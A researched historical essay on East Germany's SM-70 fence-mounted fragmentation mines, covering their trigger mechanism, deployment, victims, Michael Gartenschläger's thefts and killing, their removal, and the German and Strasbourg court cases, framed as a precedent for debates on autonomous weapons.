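# East Germany's SM-70 border devices as a precedent for autonomous weapons

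## What the SM-70 was and how it worked

The SM-70 (*Splittermine Modell 1970*, "fragmentation mine, model 1970") was a cone-shaped explosive device that East Germany fixed to its border fence with West Germany from about 1970 and removed by the end of 1984. Anyone who climbed or cut the fence was likely to disturb a wire, which worked a switch that closed an electrical circuit and set off the charge, spraying steel fragments. Germans called the device a *Selbstschussanlage*, a "self-firing installation", which English writers usually translate as "automatic firing device". East Germany installed it on parts of the inner German border, which ran for about 1,390 km between the two states, but never on the Berlin Wall.

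No guard aimed an SM-70 or commanded it to fire. This invites comparison with autonomous weapons, which, roughly speaking, select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. How good the comparison is depends heavily on the hardware and on what the guards could still do after arming the device.

Writers on military technology describe people as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the particular attack. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody approves the particular attack and nobody can stop it. A border guard with a rifle is clearly in the loop. At a fence with SM-70s, the guards were out of the loop when a device fired, although other people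 had earlier chosen the place, hung the devices and connected them.

In July 1976, West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, was preparing a speech to the United Nations. According to Seewald's *Völkerrecht und DDR-Grenzregime*, a 2016 article on international law and the East German border, Genscher thought the devices went further than the guards' orders to shoot, because a person facing a patrol could break off the escape and a victim of the devices could not. Patrols may not always have given people that chance. *Verwundet geborgen* (Schmole, 2015), a study of people wounded at the border, reprints the testimony of a woman whose fiancé was shot dead on top of the fence in June 1973. She had heard no warning call. Still, a guard was able to shout first or miss on purpose.

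### The border before the SM-70

East Germany fortified the border to keep its own citizens in. About two and a half million Germans left for the West between 1949 and 1961, according to the European Court of Human Rights judgment on three former East German leaders (reproduced in MELA Project, 2019). In August 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall. Schmole recounts that a month later it agreed with the Soviet Union to fortify the long rural border as well, and that its engineers buried more than a million mines along some 800 km between 1961 and 1983.

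Buried mines had practical drawbacks. The wooden casings of the most common early type rotted, animals set the mines off, and floods carried some into fields and streams on either side. From the late 1960s, East Germany also replaced its barbed wire with a fence of expanded steel mesh, more than 3 m high in most places, with sharp-edged openings too small for fingers to grip. The SM-70 was part of this new fence.

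The SM-70 was the last in a series of obstacles. Around 1980, a person coming from the east had to get through a restricted zone 5 km deep, climb a signal fence whose wires set off an alarm, and cross a strip of land that guards watched from towers and bunkers. They then had to cross a band of bare earth, raked to show footprints, before reaching the mesh fence. The land just beyond that fence was still East German, because the builders had set the fence back 20 m to 2 km from the actual boundary.

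### From the wire to the fragments

The best evidence of how the trigger worked is a set of drawings dated 20 April 1974. The defence ministry and the manufacturer, a state-owned chemical works near Dessau called VEB Chemiewerk Kapen, used them in their acceptance conditions for the device. The drawings survive in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, and are explained in the online Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*.

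A funnel-shaped body held an explosive charge and metal fragments. Below it, a steel tube housed a switch attached to taut wires that ran along the fence. The wires normally held the switch in a middle position, with the firing circuit open. Leaning on or pulling a wire raised the tension and cutting one lowered it, and either change made the switch close the circuit. Current then set off the charge, which blew the fragments out of the mouth of the funnel. Wire cutters therefore didn't help an escapee, which is the main difference from the simplest kind of tripwire, where only a pull has any effect.

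Germany's Federal Court of Justice later described the funnel's filling as TNT and about 80 metal cubes, in a judgment published in HRR-Strafrecht, an online journal of criminal law. In another judgment in the same journal, the court gave the number as about 90 sharp-edged fragments. Either figure may be rounded, and the difference matters little. Reference works commonly give the charge as 110 g of TNT, the lethal range as 25 m and the maximum range as 120 m. The archive's description of the drawings includes neither charge nor range, so those numbers have weaker support than the account of the trigger.

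The total weight usually given for the SM-70, 191 g, is almost certainly wrong for a complete device. The TNT accounts for 110 g of it, and eighty steel cubes measuring 5 mm on a side would weigh about 79 g. That leaves 2 g for a funnel 15 cm across and a switch in a steel tube. Someone may have weighed, or calculated, only the filling.

Sources also disagree about where the funnel pointed. The Federal Court of Justice found that the fragments spread in a cone parallel to the fence, and METIS's munitions database entry, *SM-70*, likewise describes the mine as firing horizontally along the border. The Stasi Mediathek describes the devices as scattering fragments into East German territory. Both descriptions can be true because the devices hung on the eastern face of the fence. A cone with its axis along the mesh would sweep the ground where a climber stood and spread inland as it widened.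 In most places, fragments that went through the mesh would also have landed in East Germany, because its territory extended beyond the fence. Firing along the fence made sense because it put the densest part of the spray where the escapee was and kept the weapon from shooting at the West.

The two SM-70s that a former political prisoner stole from the fence in 1976 had no sensor apart from the wire and could not turn towards anyone. Stasi Mediathek's *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* explains that East Germany denied the device existed and that the West knew very little about its construction before the theft. The German name, which means "self-firing installation", had led many people to imagine a gun that found its target, and even Western intelligence services for a time believed in something of the kind.

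### What people still controlled

Identifiable people chose which sections of the fence would carry SM-70s and kept the devices live, but none of them chose the victim. The Federal Court of Justice traced border security to the command's annual basic orders, which passed from the minister of national defence down through the levels of the border troops. Engineers then hung the devices on particular stretches of fence and wired them together.

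Command towers along the border, lower than the ordinary watchtowers, received signals from the alarm wires and registered SM-70 detonations, so that guards could send a patrol to the right place. British Army staff counted 60 of these command posts in 1983. Help did not always come quickly, however. Schmole reports the court testimony of Holger Weck, who suffered life-threatening wounds from the devices and lay at the fence for an hour and a half before anyone took him to hospital.

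Whether a guard in the tower could also switch a section off is harder to establish. A switch would have been technically easy to provide, since cutting the power would disable the electrical firing circuit, and repair crews would have had good reason to want one. But descriptions of the command towers list remote controls for gates, lamps and searchlights and do not mention the mines. This matters for the classification because a switch would have given the officer on duty some control over whether a stretch of fence was dangerous on a given night. Even then, the officer could not have stopped a particular firing, because the mine exploded far too soon after someone touched the wire for anyone to notice and react.

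### Numbers, spacing and cost

Most accounts repeat the figure of 60,000 devices on 440 km of border. A British Army information sheet of July 1984, reproduced in BAOR Locations' *Inner German Border*, gives a much lower figure for 1983 of about 37,200 charges on 385 km. The table shows what each would mean on the ground.

| | Commonly repeated figures | British Army sheet, for 1983 |
|---|---|---|
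| Devices | 60,000 | about 37,200 |
| Length of fence | 440 km | 385 km |
| Devices per km | 136 | 97 |
| One device every | 7.3 m | 10.3 m |
| Spacing within a row, if there were three rows | 22 m | 31 m |

The British figures better match descriptions that put the devices about 10 m apart. The larger total may include replacements for devices that had gone off or failed, or sections that East Germany had cleared before the British count, since dismantling began in 1983. In both cases the SM-70 covered a little under a third of the border.

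The last row of the table assumes that the SM-70s were mounted in three rows. Three rows at different heights would make it hard to climb over or crawl under the wires, but the British sheet gives a number of rows only for the buried mines, which had three. If the SM-70s also had three, the commonly repeated total implies that neighbouring devices in the same row were 22 m apart, just inside the stated lethal range of 25 m, so each one covered the gap to the next. At a spacing of 31 m, each row would have had gaps that only the other rows could have covered.

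Over time, SM-70s increasingly replaced buried mines. In 1976, SM-70s lined 248 km of the border and minefields covered 491 km. By 1983, according to the British count, the minefields were down to 154 km, but at about 3,000 mines per kilometre, that still left more than 460,000 mines in the ground.

Installation cost about 100,000 East German marks per kilometre, or 44 million marks for 440 km. For 60,000 devices, that is about 730 marks each. If the number of devices per kilometre was closer to the British figure, each one cost a little over 1,000 marks.

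### Accidental firings

Force on a wire triggered the SM-70, so many things other than refugees could set it off. In the early years, even a bird perching on a wire could fire the mine. The border troops strung a second, dead wire slightly above the first live one to give birds a safe place to sit, but this "bird wire" only partly solved the problem. Strong wind, snow, ice, falling branches, growing brambles and deer continued to set off the devices, as did West Germans who threw stones at the fence. One East German who found a deer killed by an SM-70 said that about 5 m of the ground looked as if it had been raked.

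Damp damaged the electrical firing parts, so for a while the troops laid additional buried mines, which the SM-70 was supposed to make unnecessary. From 1973, plastic boxes protected part of the device from the weather and also made it harder for people on the western side to see how it worked.

An accidental explosion used up the device and left a gap in the line until someone fitted another. It also showed up in the command tower like any other detonation. Because the signal was the same whatever had triggered the mine, the guards then had to find out whether a person or an animal lay at the fence.

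### Why East Germany wanted it

The head of the border troops, Erich Peter, ordered trials of the SM-70 on 9 October 1970, to start on 1 January 1971. Seewald quotes his stated aim of reaching "a new quality" in the border's fortification to make border security more effective. The Federal Court of Justice dates the first isolated installations to 1970 and the systematic ones to early 1972. It also found that they were meant to make the existing mine barriers more effective. Residents of Upper Franconia, in northern Bavaria, could watch from the western side as troops mined a nine-kilometre stretch. Ten years after Peter's order, an East German analysis rated the SM-70 the most effective barrier "under peacetime conditions".

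The best-known statement of what the leadership wanted comes from a discussion of the border on 3 May 1974 by the National Defence Council, which headed East Germany's military command. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Einwandfreies Schussfeld gewährleisten* prints an extract from the minutes. Erich Honecker, the party leader, told the Council that every breakthrough damaged the country and that the aim must be to allow none. He wanted a clear field of fire everywhere, ruthless use of firearms against people trying to cross, and commendations for guards who had used theirs successfully. He also wanted the installations laid out so that they did not harm East Germany's reputation, which was hard to reconcile with having thousands of explosive charges on the fence.

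The SM-70 was an addition to the armed guard, and the documents do not show how many soldiers it replaced, if any. Writers sometimes suppose that it was meant to reduce the number of soldiers needed, or to do the killing that reluctant guards might avoid. Neither idea is far-fetched. Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, publicly urged the guards in 1962 to shoot wide, and East Germany gave medals and cash to soldiers who stopped an escape, presumably because it could not take their shooting for granted. But Peter did not mention manpower or the guards' nerve when he stated the device's aim, and the extract from the 1974 minutes does not mention them either, or the SM-70 itself. More than two years after the systematic installation began, Honecker, the party leader, was still asking for more determined shooting by guards, and in 1983 the British counted 721 concrete observation towers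 along the border.

According to one story about the design's origin, Erich Lutter, an SS officer who ran the weapons section of the Reich Security Main Office, drew up plans in 1942 for a "sniper mine" on the fences of concentration camps and ghettos, so that very few guards could stop prisoners from escaping. The SS never built it. The journalist Georg Bensch claims that the plans fell into Soviet hands after the war and that East Germany worked from them. The first East German devices followed in 1966, with help from a Czechoslovak military institute. The developers tested them between Salzwedel and Arendsee by driving pigs into the line of fire.

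The link between 1942 and 1966 rests on Bensch's account. To confirm it, a historian would want to find Lutter's drawings in a Soviet or East German file, or a reference to them by the engineers who built the prototypes. Resemblance alone is poor evidence, because a wire that fires a weapon at whoever touches it is an old idea. Gamekeepers used spring guns against poachers long before the SS existed, and engineers trying to close a fence could have arrived at the SM-70 without Lutter's help.

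## Deaths at the fence and the thefts that exposed the device

There seems to be no reliable count of the people the SM-70 killed or injured. The best available figure for deaths is 15, made up of 14 refugees and one border soldier. Birgit Neumann-Becker (2022), then Saxony-Anhalt's commissioner for the legacy of the East German dictatorship, gave this figure in *SM-70 – Die Selbstschussanlagen an der innerdeutschen Grenze*, the announcement of a public lecture. The announcement doesn't name the dead or explain how they were counted, so readers cannot check the cases. Neumann-Becker described the injured as uncounted.

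Berlin's public prosecutors documented their figures better, but they counted SM-70s and buried mines together. *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* (Hertle and Sälter, 2006) reprints their table of June 2000, which lists 33 deaths from mines of either kind and 237 from gunfire or other violence by border forces. All the mine deaths happened on the inner German border after August 1961. Border forces killed 50 people there by other means in the same period, so mines account for two in five of the violent deaths that the prosecutors could prove there. Subtracting the 15 SM-70 deaths from the 33 would leave 18 for buried mines, but the two counts may not have followed the same rules.

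Mines of both kinds also injured 253 people, 152 of them civilians and 101 border soldiers. Presumably so many were soldiers because they had to lay, inspect and repair the mines.

Schmole reports that specialists usually put the number of people injured from all causes, including gunfire, at about 1,000, but argues for at least 6,000. West German government files from the late 1960s show five or six injured people for every death, and files from early 1973 show seven. Schmole therefore multiplied existing death totals by six, which gives about 2,500 injured for a total of 421 deaths and 8,082 for a total of 1,347. The figure of 6,000 is a rough guess because Schmole calls the source of the larger death total very problematic. It also does not separate injuries caused by the SM-70 from those caused by other weapons.

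### Why the totals for the border differ

Hertle and Sälter compared the older death totals for the whole border, including Berlin. Three German universities later researched the deaths case by case, and the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) reports their results in *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (2023).

| Who counted | Published | Deaths | What they counted |
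|---|---|---|---|
| Salzgitter registration office | 1991 | 197 | Suspected crimes known in the West |
| Salzgitter, revised | 1993 | 274 | The same, with more cases |
| Berlin prosecutors | 1999 | 270 | Proven acts of violence only |
| Police investigators | 2001 | 421 | Criminal acts, including suspected ones |
| Working Group 13 August | 2005 | 1,135 | Any death linked to escape or the border, many unchecked |
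| Three universities | 2023 | 919 | Deaths of Germans, including accidents and suicides |

The Salzgitter office, in West Germany, collected evidence of East German crimes. It relied on witnesses, including deserters from the border troops, and had no access to East German archives. After reunification, police investigators went through more than 40,000 volumes of East German files. The prosecutors counted only deaths for which they could prove that somebody else was criminally responsible, so their total of 270 is a minimum.

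The Working Group 13 August, the association that runs the museum at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin, counted a much wider range of deaths, including guards' suicides and unidentified bodies from border rivers. It announced 825 deaths in 1995 but had no evidence for 258 of them, which it later dropped. Its list also gave a date of death in 1966 for a woman who was still alive in the early 1990s. Hertle and Sälter removed the groups with no clear link to the border, which left about 780 deaths, many of them still doubtful.

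Of the 919 deaths in the universities' total, 429 occurred during escape attempts, 133 of them on the inner German border and the rest in Berlin, in the Baltic or on the borders of other communist states. Another 236 were East German border soldiers, including 111 who died in firearms accidents on the inner German border. Including or excluding those 111 men changes the total far more than any uncertainty about SM-70 deaths. The breakdown lists five soldiers who died in mine accidents but has no category for refugees killed by mines.

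Even careful classification of the deaths depends on what officers wrote down at the time. The border forces' records mention 204 suicides, which the researchers could not check individually. Staadt (2017) reports in *Suizide in den Grenztruppen* that superiors sometimes passed off a suicide as a firearms accident to hide their own share of the blame.

### The death of André Bauer

André Bauer and René Seiptius, both 17, tried to cross the border near the village of Elend, in the Harz mountains, on 7 August 1981. Mines exploded and badly wounded them both. Schmole, drawing on a Stasi report written the same day, writes that border soldiers dragged them into nearby woods so that nobody on the West German side could see them. They reached a hospital only after two hours. Bauer died of his injuries soon afterwards, and Seiptius survived.

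Schmole calls the weapons mines but does not name the type or explain which of the two friends set them off. They were quite possibly SM-70s, because the device had replaced many of the buried mines by 1981, but this account alone does not prove it.

A border troops regulation of March 1977 required soldiers to move dead or injured refugees to where the "enemy" could not see them, and left all further steps to the regimental commander. The troops also used their own medical vehicles, which could take longer to arrive than a civilian ambulance. These often came without a doctor, because the caller was not allowed to mention that somebody was badly hurt.

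The secrecy continued in hospital. Admission books often lacked the patients' names, and some medical records gave false names and dates of birth. In 1980 the Stasi's office in Gera ordered that nobody injured in an escape attempt be allowed to emigrate, because their scars could serve as propaganda in the West. These practices are a large part of why historians still cannot count the injured.

### Gartenschläger's thefts

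East Germany arrested Michael Gartenschläger, then 17, on 19 August 1961, six days after it began building the Berlin Wall. A court convicted him as a member of a group that, according to DW's *Death on the German Border* (2003), had written graffiti and burned down a barn. Prosecutors wanted the death penalty, but he received a life sentence because of his age. He served almost ten years before West Germany bought his freedom in 1971, and he then helped people escape East Germany.

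DW reports that he learned about the SM-70 in 1975 and decided to get one for the West German authorities. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2005) found that his years in prison had made him want to embarrass East Germany before the world. He may also have had a more personal reason. *'Death strip' wins one-man war* (Thomson, 1976), a report for the *Observer*'s news service, describes a campaign to free his fiancée, who was apparently still in an East German prison.

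On the night of 27 to 28 March 1976, Gartenschläger and his helpers set off an SM-70 from a safe distance. According to Stasi Mediathek, this was a rehearsal, though neither side recognised it as such at first. Accidental firings were so common that another explosion may not have seemed worth investigating. On 30 March he returned to the same place, near Wendisch Lieps in the north, and took a complete device off the fence.

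The Stasi found out some days later that a mine was missing. Stasi-Mediathek's *Aktennotiz von einem besonderen Vorkommnis an der Staatsgrenze* describes a Stasi note of 6 April that listed the stolen parts and set out measures for the manufacturer to take quickly to prevent another theft. The measures either did not work or came too late, and Gartenschläger stole a second SM-70 nearby on the night before 23 April, according to the BGH. Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Wall, dates the second theft to 24 April, but by then the Stasi was already sending men to the site in response.

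Gartenschläger showed the devices to West German authorities, to two magazines and to the Working Group 13 August. If the Stasi did not already know who had taken the first device, it learned from *Der Spiegel*'s article of 16 April.

### The ambush

Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, ordered his officers to prevent further thefts, whatever it took. They were to arrest Gartenschläger if possible, to learn about accomplices, and otherwise to "destroy" him, which the BGH read as an order to kill. On 24 April the commander of a special Stasi company took eleven men to the border and brought in eight more after a planning meeting. The men carried Kalashnikovs and two light machine guns.

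They chose a place where the border turned at a right angle and the fence stood 30 m back from it, leaving a strip of East German land on the fence's western side. Four men lay in the grass there, about 5 m in front of the fence. Floodlights lit the ground behind the fence, but the strip where the men waited was dark.

The East Germans had also switched off the SM-70s at the bend to protect their own men. People could therefore turn off the devices along a stretch of fence, although the judgment does not state where the switch was or who was normally authorized to use it.

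Gartenschläger arrived with two companions at about 22:30 on 30 April. All three had guns and had blackened their faces with shoe polish. The new lights and some suspicious noises worried the other two, who urged him to give up. He refused, but agreed to set off the mine at the corner instead of stealing it, though it would probably not have fired because the power was off.

Gartenschläger was 5 to 10 m from the corner of the fence when one of the four men in the grass noticed him and made a metallic noise while reaching for his weapon. Gartenschläger may then have fired once or twice. All four men fired on automatic, hit him three times in the upper body, and kept shooting for several seconds after he fell. His companions escaped. The Saxony-Anhalt commissioner's office, in *Die Stasi tötete Gartenschläger, weil er der Welt die Wahrheit zeigen wollte* (2026), puts the total at about 140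 shots. The Stasi had his body examined anonymously and gave the gunmen a medal they were not allowed to wear.

The Stasi archive dates the death to 30 April, and the BGH counted the time limit for prosecution from that day. DW and some other accounts give 1 May, probably because of the German way of naming a night after the following morning, as in the BGH's phrase "the night to 1 May".

The men who shot him belonged to the Stasi. Their company wore border troops' uniforms and posed as a border troops unit, so Thomson and DW understandably call them border guards. Graupner (2005) writes in *Last Berlin Wall Shooting Case Closes* that the company's commander, Wolfgang Singer, fired the fatal shots. But the BGH found that Singer helped plan the ambush and picked the men, and that the four men in the grass did the shooting.

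### The acquittals

Nobody went to prison for the killing. In March 2000 a court in Schwerin acquitted three of the gunmen of attempted murder, and prosecutors had already dropped the case against the fourth. Witnesses had testified that Gartenschläger fired first, but DW points out that there was no gunpowder on his hand. The judge decided that everything was possible and nothing could be proven, so the acquittal did not establish that Gartenschläger fired first.

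In 2003 a Berlin court tried Singer and his superior, Helmut Heckel. It acquitted Heckel for lack of evidence that he had effectively taken part in the order to kill. It ended the case against Singer because the time limit for prosecution had passed, but in February 2005 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) replaced that ruling with an acquittal.

The BGH reasoned that if the gunmen might have been defending themselves, Singer could not be convicted of taking part in an unlawful killing. He had still called on others to commit a murder, but under East German law this unsuccessful incitement carried at most two years in prison, and the time limit for prosecuting it had expired in October 2000. West German law would have allowed a later prosecution for attempted incitement to murder, but the only ground for calling the planned killing murder was that it exploited an unsuspecting victim, and the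 judges thought that three armed men with blackened faces were expecting an attack.

The BGH did not accept that the plan was lawful. It held that East Germany's practice of killing refugees was too plainly unjust to excuse the people who carried it out, and it applied the same principle to the killing of someone trying to dismantle a mine.

### What the stolen mines proved

Until the thefts, East Germany could deny that the devices existed, and no one in the West could produce one. The denial mattered to its leaders because they wanted international recognition. They had signed a treaty on relations with West Germany in 1972 and taken part in the Helsinki conference on European security in 1975. In the BGH's view, the stolen mines humiliated East Germany around the world and showed that it had lied.

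The device that Gartenschläger brought back could fire only once, in the direction that someone had fixed when mounting it. This corrected the Western belief in a gun that aimed itself, which had been easy to hold when the only evidence was a misleading name and some boxes on a distant fence.

Some news reports continued to describe the devices as guns. Two weeks after Gartenschläger's death, a newspaper printed Thomson's description of them as "scatter-guns", and DW called them "self-firing guns" in 2003.

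Despite the publicity, East Germany kept the mines up for several years, and between 1976 and 1983 it lengthened the stretches of fence that carried them by more than half.

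## Why the devices were removed and who was punished

On 1 July 1983 East Germany's defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, proposed that the National Defence Council move the SM-70s from the front fence to a site further inland. He also wanted to modernise the old minefields. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1994), later quoted some of his reasons. The devices hung only 30 to 50 m from the boundary, so people could easily attack them from the western side. Escapees who set one off could still reach the West within moments, wounded or not. Western observers could watch and record the soldiers recovering the wounded and the dead.

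Honecker went further, telling the Council that East Germany had to avert political damage and give its opponents less material for propaganda, and that it should aim for a border that worked without mines. The Council approved Hoffmann's proposal on condition that he took such remarks into account.

Honecker publicly announced the dismantling on 5 October 1983. According to Chronik der Mauer, the last SM-70s were gone by 31 December 1984 and the buried mines by 1 July 1985. The BGH gives the same date for the mines, but another Chronik der Mauer entry gives 31 July. The SM-70s stayed live in the meantime. Frank Mater, aged 20, set one off on 22 March 1984, more than five months after the announcement, and died of his wounds.

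The border troops cleared the buried mines in 1985, but they could only lift the ones they found, and floods had already carried some away from where the engineers had buried them. The mines they missed probably explain why some accounts suggest that the buried mines stayed in the ground until 1990, and why Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg, a state website for schools, describes lifting them as a problem that followed the opening of the border. After reunification, clearance teams searched the old minefields again and finished in 1995.

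### What replaced the SM-70

East Germany replaced the explosives with a better alarm. Chronik der Mauer describes the new "Border and Signal Fence II" as a steel mesh barrier with Y-shaped brackets along the top. Each arm of a bracket carried four signal wires, and another 16 ran along the eastern side of the fence. Breaking a wire, or touching two at once, triggered an alarm that appeared only on a display in the command post. The older signal fence sounded its alarm on the spot, which gave an escapee at least a theoretical chance to turn back. With the new fence, guards could seal off the section before the escapee knew the alarm had been triggered.

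Removing the devices did not obviously make the border easier to cross. West German authorities counted about 230 people who broke through the fortifications, including those around Berlin, in 1983, about 160 in 1985 and nearly 600 in 1988. These figures cover only successful escapes, and East Germany let tens of thousands of people leave legally in 1984, which may have reduced the number who tried to escape.

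The guards also kept their rifles and remained under orders to shoot. Stasi-Mediathek dates the effective end of those orders to April 1989, when Honecker gave an oral instruction that Egon Krenz, the party's secretary for security, passed on to the military. More than a year later, by 1 August 1990, workers had dismantled less than 98 km of the roughly 1,257 km of forward barriers on the border with West Germany, according to an official inventory, Chronik der Mauer's *Abbau der Grenzsicherungsanlagen an der Staatsgrenze der DDR* (1990).

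### Whether a treaty required the removal

Chronik der Mauer attributes the dismantling to the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's Protocol II prohibits directing mines, booby-traps and similar devices against civilians "in all circumstances". It took effect for East Germany on 2 December 1983, two months after Honecker's announcement. The SM-70 fits the protocol's definition of a mine, which covers munitions placed on or near the ground or another surface and designed to explode when a person touches or approaches them.

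However, the protocol almost certainly did not apply to the fence. Article 1 of the convention limits it and its protocols to the situations covered by Article 2 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions (declared war, other armed conflict between states, and occupation) and to certain wars against colonial or foreign rule. A government killing its own citizens at a peacetime border fits none of these. The words "in all circumstances" rule out excuses such as defence or reprisal within a conflict, but do not extend the treaty to peacetime.

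East Germany did not act as though the protocol bound it there, either. It had ratified the convention in July 1982, a year before Hoffmann proposed to reinstall the SM-70s inland, where they would have threatened the same civilians. It also kept buried mines in place for about nineteen months after the protocol took effect. The treaty may still have been a political reason for the removal, though not a legal one, because joining a ban on aiming mines at civilians while hanging them on a fence to stop civilians added to the leadership's embarrassment.

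The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life and the right to leave one's country, did apply in peacetime. East Germany ratified it in November 1974. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) recounts how East Germany avoided formal censure by the United Nations. Between 1981 and 1983 more than fifty people complained to the UN that East Germany was holding its population captive, enough for the UN to speak of a consistent pattern of violations. East Germany let some of them leave, which brought the number below fifty.

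In July 1984, while East Germany was dismantling the devices, Sir Vincent Evans, the British member of the UN Human Rights Committee, raised the issue of the automatic weapons on the frontier. He pointed out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allowed the death penalty only for the most serious crimes, and that crossing a border could never be one. He called a killing by such a weapon "simply a summary execution, without trial".

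### Western money and the leadership's own reasons

At the end of June 1983, days before the Council met, the West German government agreed to guarantee a bank loan of one billion deutschmarks to East Germany. Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, had helped to arrange it. Many West Germans believed East Germany dismantled the devices in return for this money, and Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg attributes the dismantling to an agreement between the two states. On 5 July 1985, as the mine clearance was ending, West Germany also agreed to raise East Germany's interest-free overdraft from 600 million to 800 million marks.

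East Germany badly needed Western credit, so a private understanding is plausible. But it made no public promise about the fence in exchange for the loan, and the close dates alone don't prove a private one. The negotiators' notes, or a record of Honecker linking the loan to the fence, would be better evidence. Hoffmann's proposal doesn't explain why Honecker wanted to give up mines altogether when his minister only wanted to move them, or why Honecker announced the decision to the world. The loan is most useful for explaining those choices.

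Hoffmann objected to having the SM-70 so close to the West. His reasons are the most direct evidence of why the devices were removed, and they give little support to the idea that the devices had become too expensive. In the passage that the BGH quoted, he mentions neither cost nor accidental firings, and at the same meeting the Council decided to speed up the building of new barriers and alarms, which also cost money. The leaders also still believed in the weapon's ability to stop people. In September 1977 a report to the Council had called it the "most effective barrier element".

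The best-supported explanation for the removal is that the devices were damaging East Germany's image. Honecker gave this reason in a closed meeting, where he had no need to impress foreigners, and he had asked as early as 1974 for border installations that would not harm the country's reputation. West German money may well have made the decision more attractive or brought it forward. The influence of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the weakest of the three explanations.

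### The convictions of 1993 and 1994

Honecker's trial ended without a verdict in January 1993 because he was terminally ill, and he died in Chile the following year. Hoffmann had died in 1985. In September 1993, the Berlin Regional Court convicted three other members of the National Defence Council: Heinz Kessler, who had been the army's chief of staff and later defence minister; Fritz Streletz, the Council's former secretary; and Hans Albrecht, the former party leader in the border district of Suhl.

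The case covered seven deaths. An SM-70 caused four of them and a buried mine caused a fifth.

| Date | Person killed | Weapon | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 1971 | Klaus Seifert | Buried mine | Lost a foot but reached the West; died on 4 May |
| 16 January 1973 | Hans-Friedrich Franck | SM-70 | Reached the West; died the next day |
| 14 July 1974 | Wolfgang Vogler | Three SM-70s | Reached hospital after almost two hours; died the next day |
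| 7 April 1980 | Wolfgang Bothe | SM-70 | Died on 11 May after several operations |
| 22 March 1984 | Frank Mater | SM-70 | Died before he could reach hospital |
| 1 December 1984 | Michael-Horst Schmidt | Gunfire | Bled to death after guards shot him at the Berlin Wall |
| 5–6 February 1989 | Chris Gueffroy | Gunfire | Died after a guard shot him at the Berlin Wall |

The court held each defendant responsible only for deaths after he had joined the Council, which made seven for Kessler and six for Streletz.

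All three defendants knew what the mines did. In December 1971 Kessler and Streletz attended a defence ministry meeting on the SM-70. A paper for the meeting stated that the fragments had enough energy to disable anyone who tried to get through, and that 75% of the wild animals hit during the trials had suffered fatal injuries. When Hoffmann pointed out how deadly the device was, Kessler asked whether it could fire hard rubber balls instead. Honecker decided to keep the steel fragments. In July 1972 the Council approved more SM-70s with all three defendants present.

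The case was legally difficult because the defendants had neither laid a mine nor fired a shot. German law allows a court to convict someone of committing a crime "through another", but usually only when that other person is mistaken, coerced or not responsible for their actions. The Regional Court thought that the border soldiers were responsible for their actions. It also thought that the leaders lacked control over the killings, because guards made the final decision about whether and how to shoot, and border troops officers could switch the mines off when necessary. It therefore convicted Kessler and Streletz of inciting homicide and Albrecht of assisting it.

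The BGH disagreed on 26 July 1994 and convicted all three as perpetrators. It accepted that a person behind a crime is not normally a perpetrator if whoever carries it out acts with full knowledge and responsibility. But it made an exception for leaders who use an organisation in which their decision leads almost automatically to the crime. Such leaders are perpetrators if they know how the organisation works, exploit their subordinates' unconditional readiness to carry it out, and want the result as the outcome of their own action.

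The judges found that the National Defence Council fitted this description. The minister could not issue the basic orders for the border without the council's decisions. Its members received reports of the dead and knew that soldiers, who had fixed roles in a military hierarchy, obeyed those orders. The judges argued that treating the leaders as mere inciters would have understated their part, since responsibility often increases with distance from the scene of the crime.

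For the mine deaths, the court traced responsibility through the superiors who gave the orders to the soldiers who installed the weapons. It counted the installation itself as an unlawful act by those soldiers, so it did not have to find anyone who had decided to fire at Vogler or Bothe. The judges held that under East German law, knowing that refugees could die because of the mines was enough for incitement to murder, even if the leaders did not know the place, the time or the victim. The officers' ability to switch the mines off did not change the result.

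German legal scholars disagreed about this kind of liability. Some held that nobody can be a perpetrator "behind" another fully responsible perpetrator, and preferred to treat the leader and the subordinate as joint perpetrators. Claus Roxin, whose theory of organised power the BGH discussed at length, objected that joint perpetrators share a plan and divide the work. A leader at headquarters may not know who will carry out the crime, and can rely on the organisation to replace anyone who refuses. The BGH expected its own version of the idea to cover organised crime and businesses as well. It later applied the doctrine to an implied order to shoot (BGH 1996) and to members of the Politburo, the party's ruling body (BGH 1999).

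The new verdicts left Kessler's sentence at seven and a half years and Streletz's at five and a half, which the judges called mild but defensible. Albrecht's total rose from four and a half years to five years and one month, because five years was the minimum for homicide.

### The appeal to Strasbourg

Kessler and Streletz took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, together with Krenz. Krenz had joined the Politburo and the National Defence Council in 1983 and led East Germany for a few weeks in late 1989. A Berlin court had sentenced him in 1997 to six and a half years for four deaths, all from shootings. He pointed out that the Council had already decided to remove the SM-70s when he joined, so his conviction does not help establish who was responsible for them.

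The three men relied on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them. They argued that East German law had permitted the border regime. A police law of 1968 and the State Borders Act of 1982 both allowed the use of firearms to prevent a serious crime. East Germany had never prosecuted the men, and they said the state could not have survived without the border regime.

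On 22 March 2001 all seventeen judges rejected the complaint. They found that East Germany's published laws did not permit what its leaders had done. Under these laws, guards could use firearms only as a last resort, had to give a warning first in most cases, had to preserve life if possible and could never shoot at people who looked like children. The constitution protected human dignity and liberty. Article 95 of the criminal code barred anyone who violated human rights from using a law or an order as a defence.

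The mines were even harder to defend under these rules than the shootings. The Regional Court had noted that the State Borders Act required guards to weigh whether force was proportionate before they fired, and that nobody does this when a mine explodes. The Strasbourg judges also criticised the mines and automatic devices for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect".

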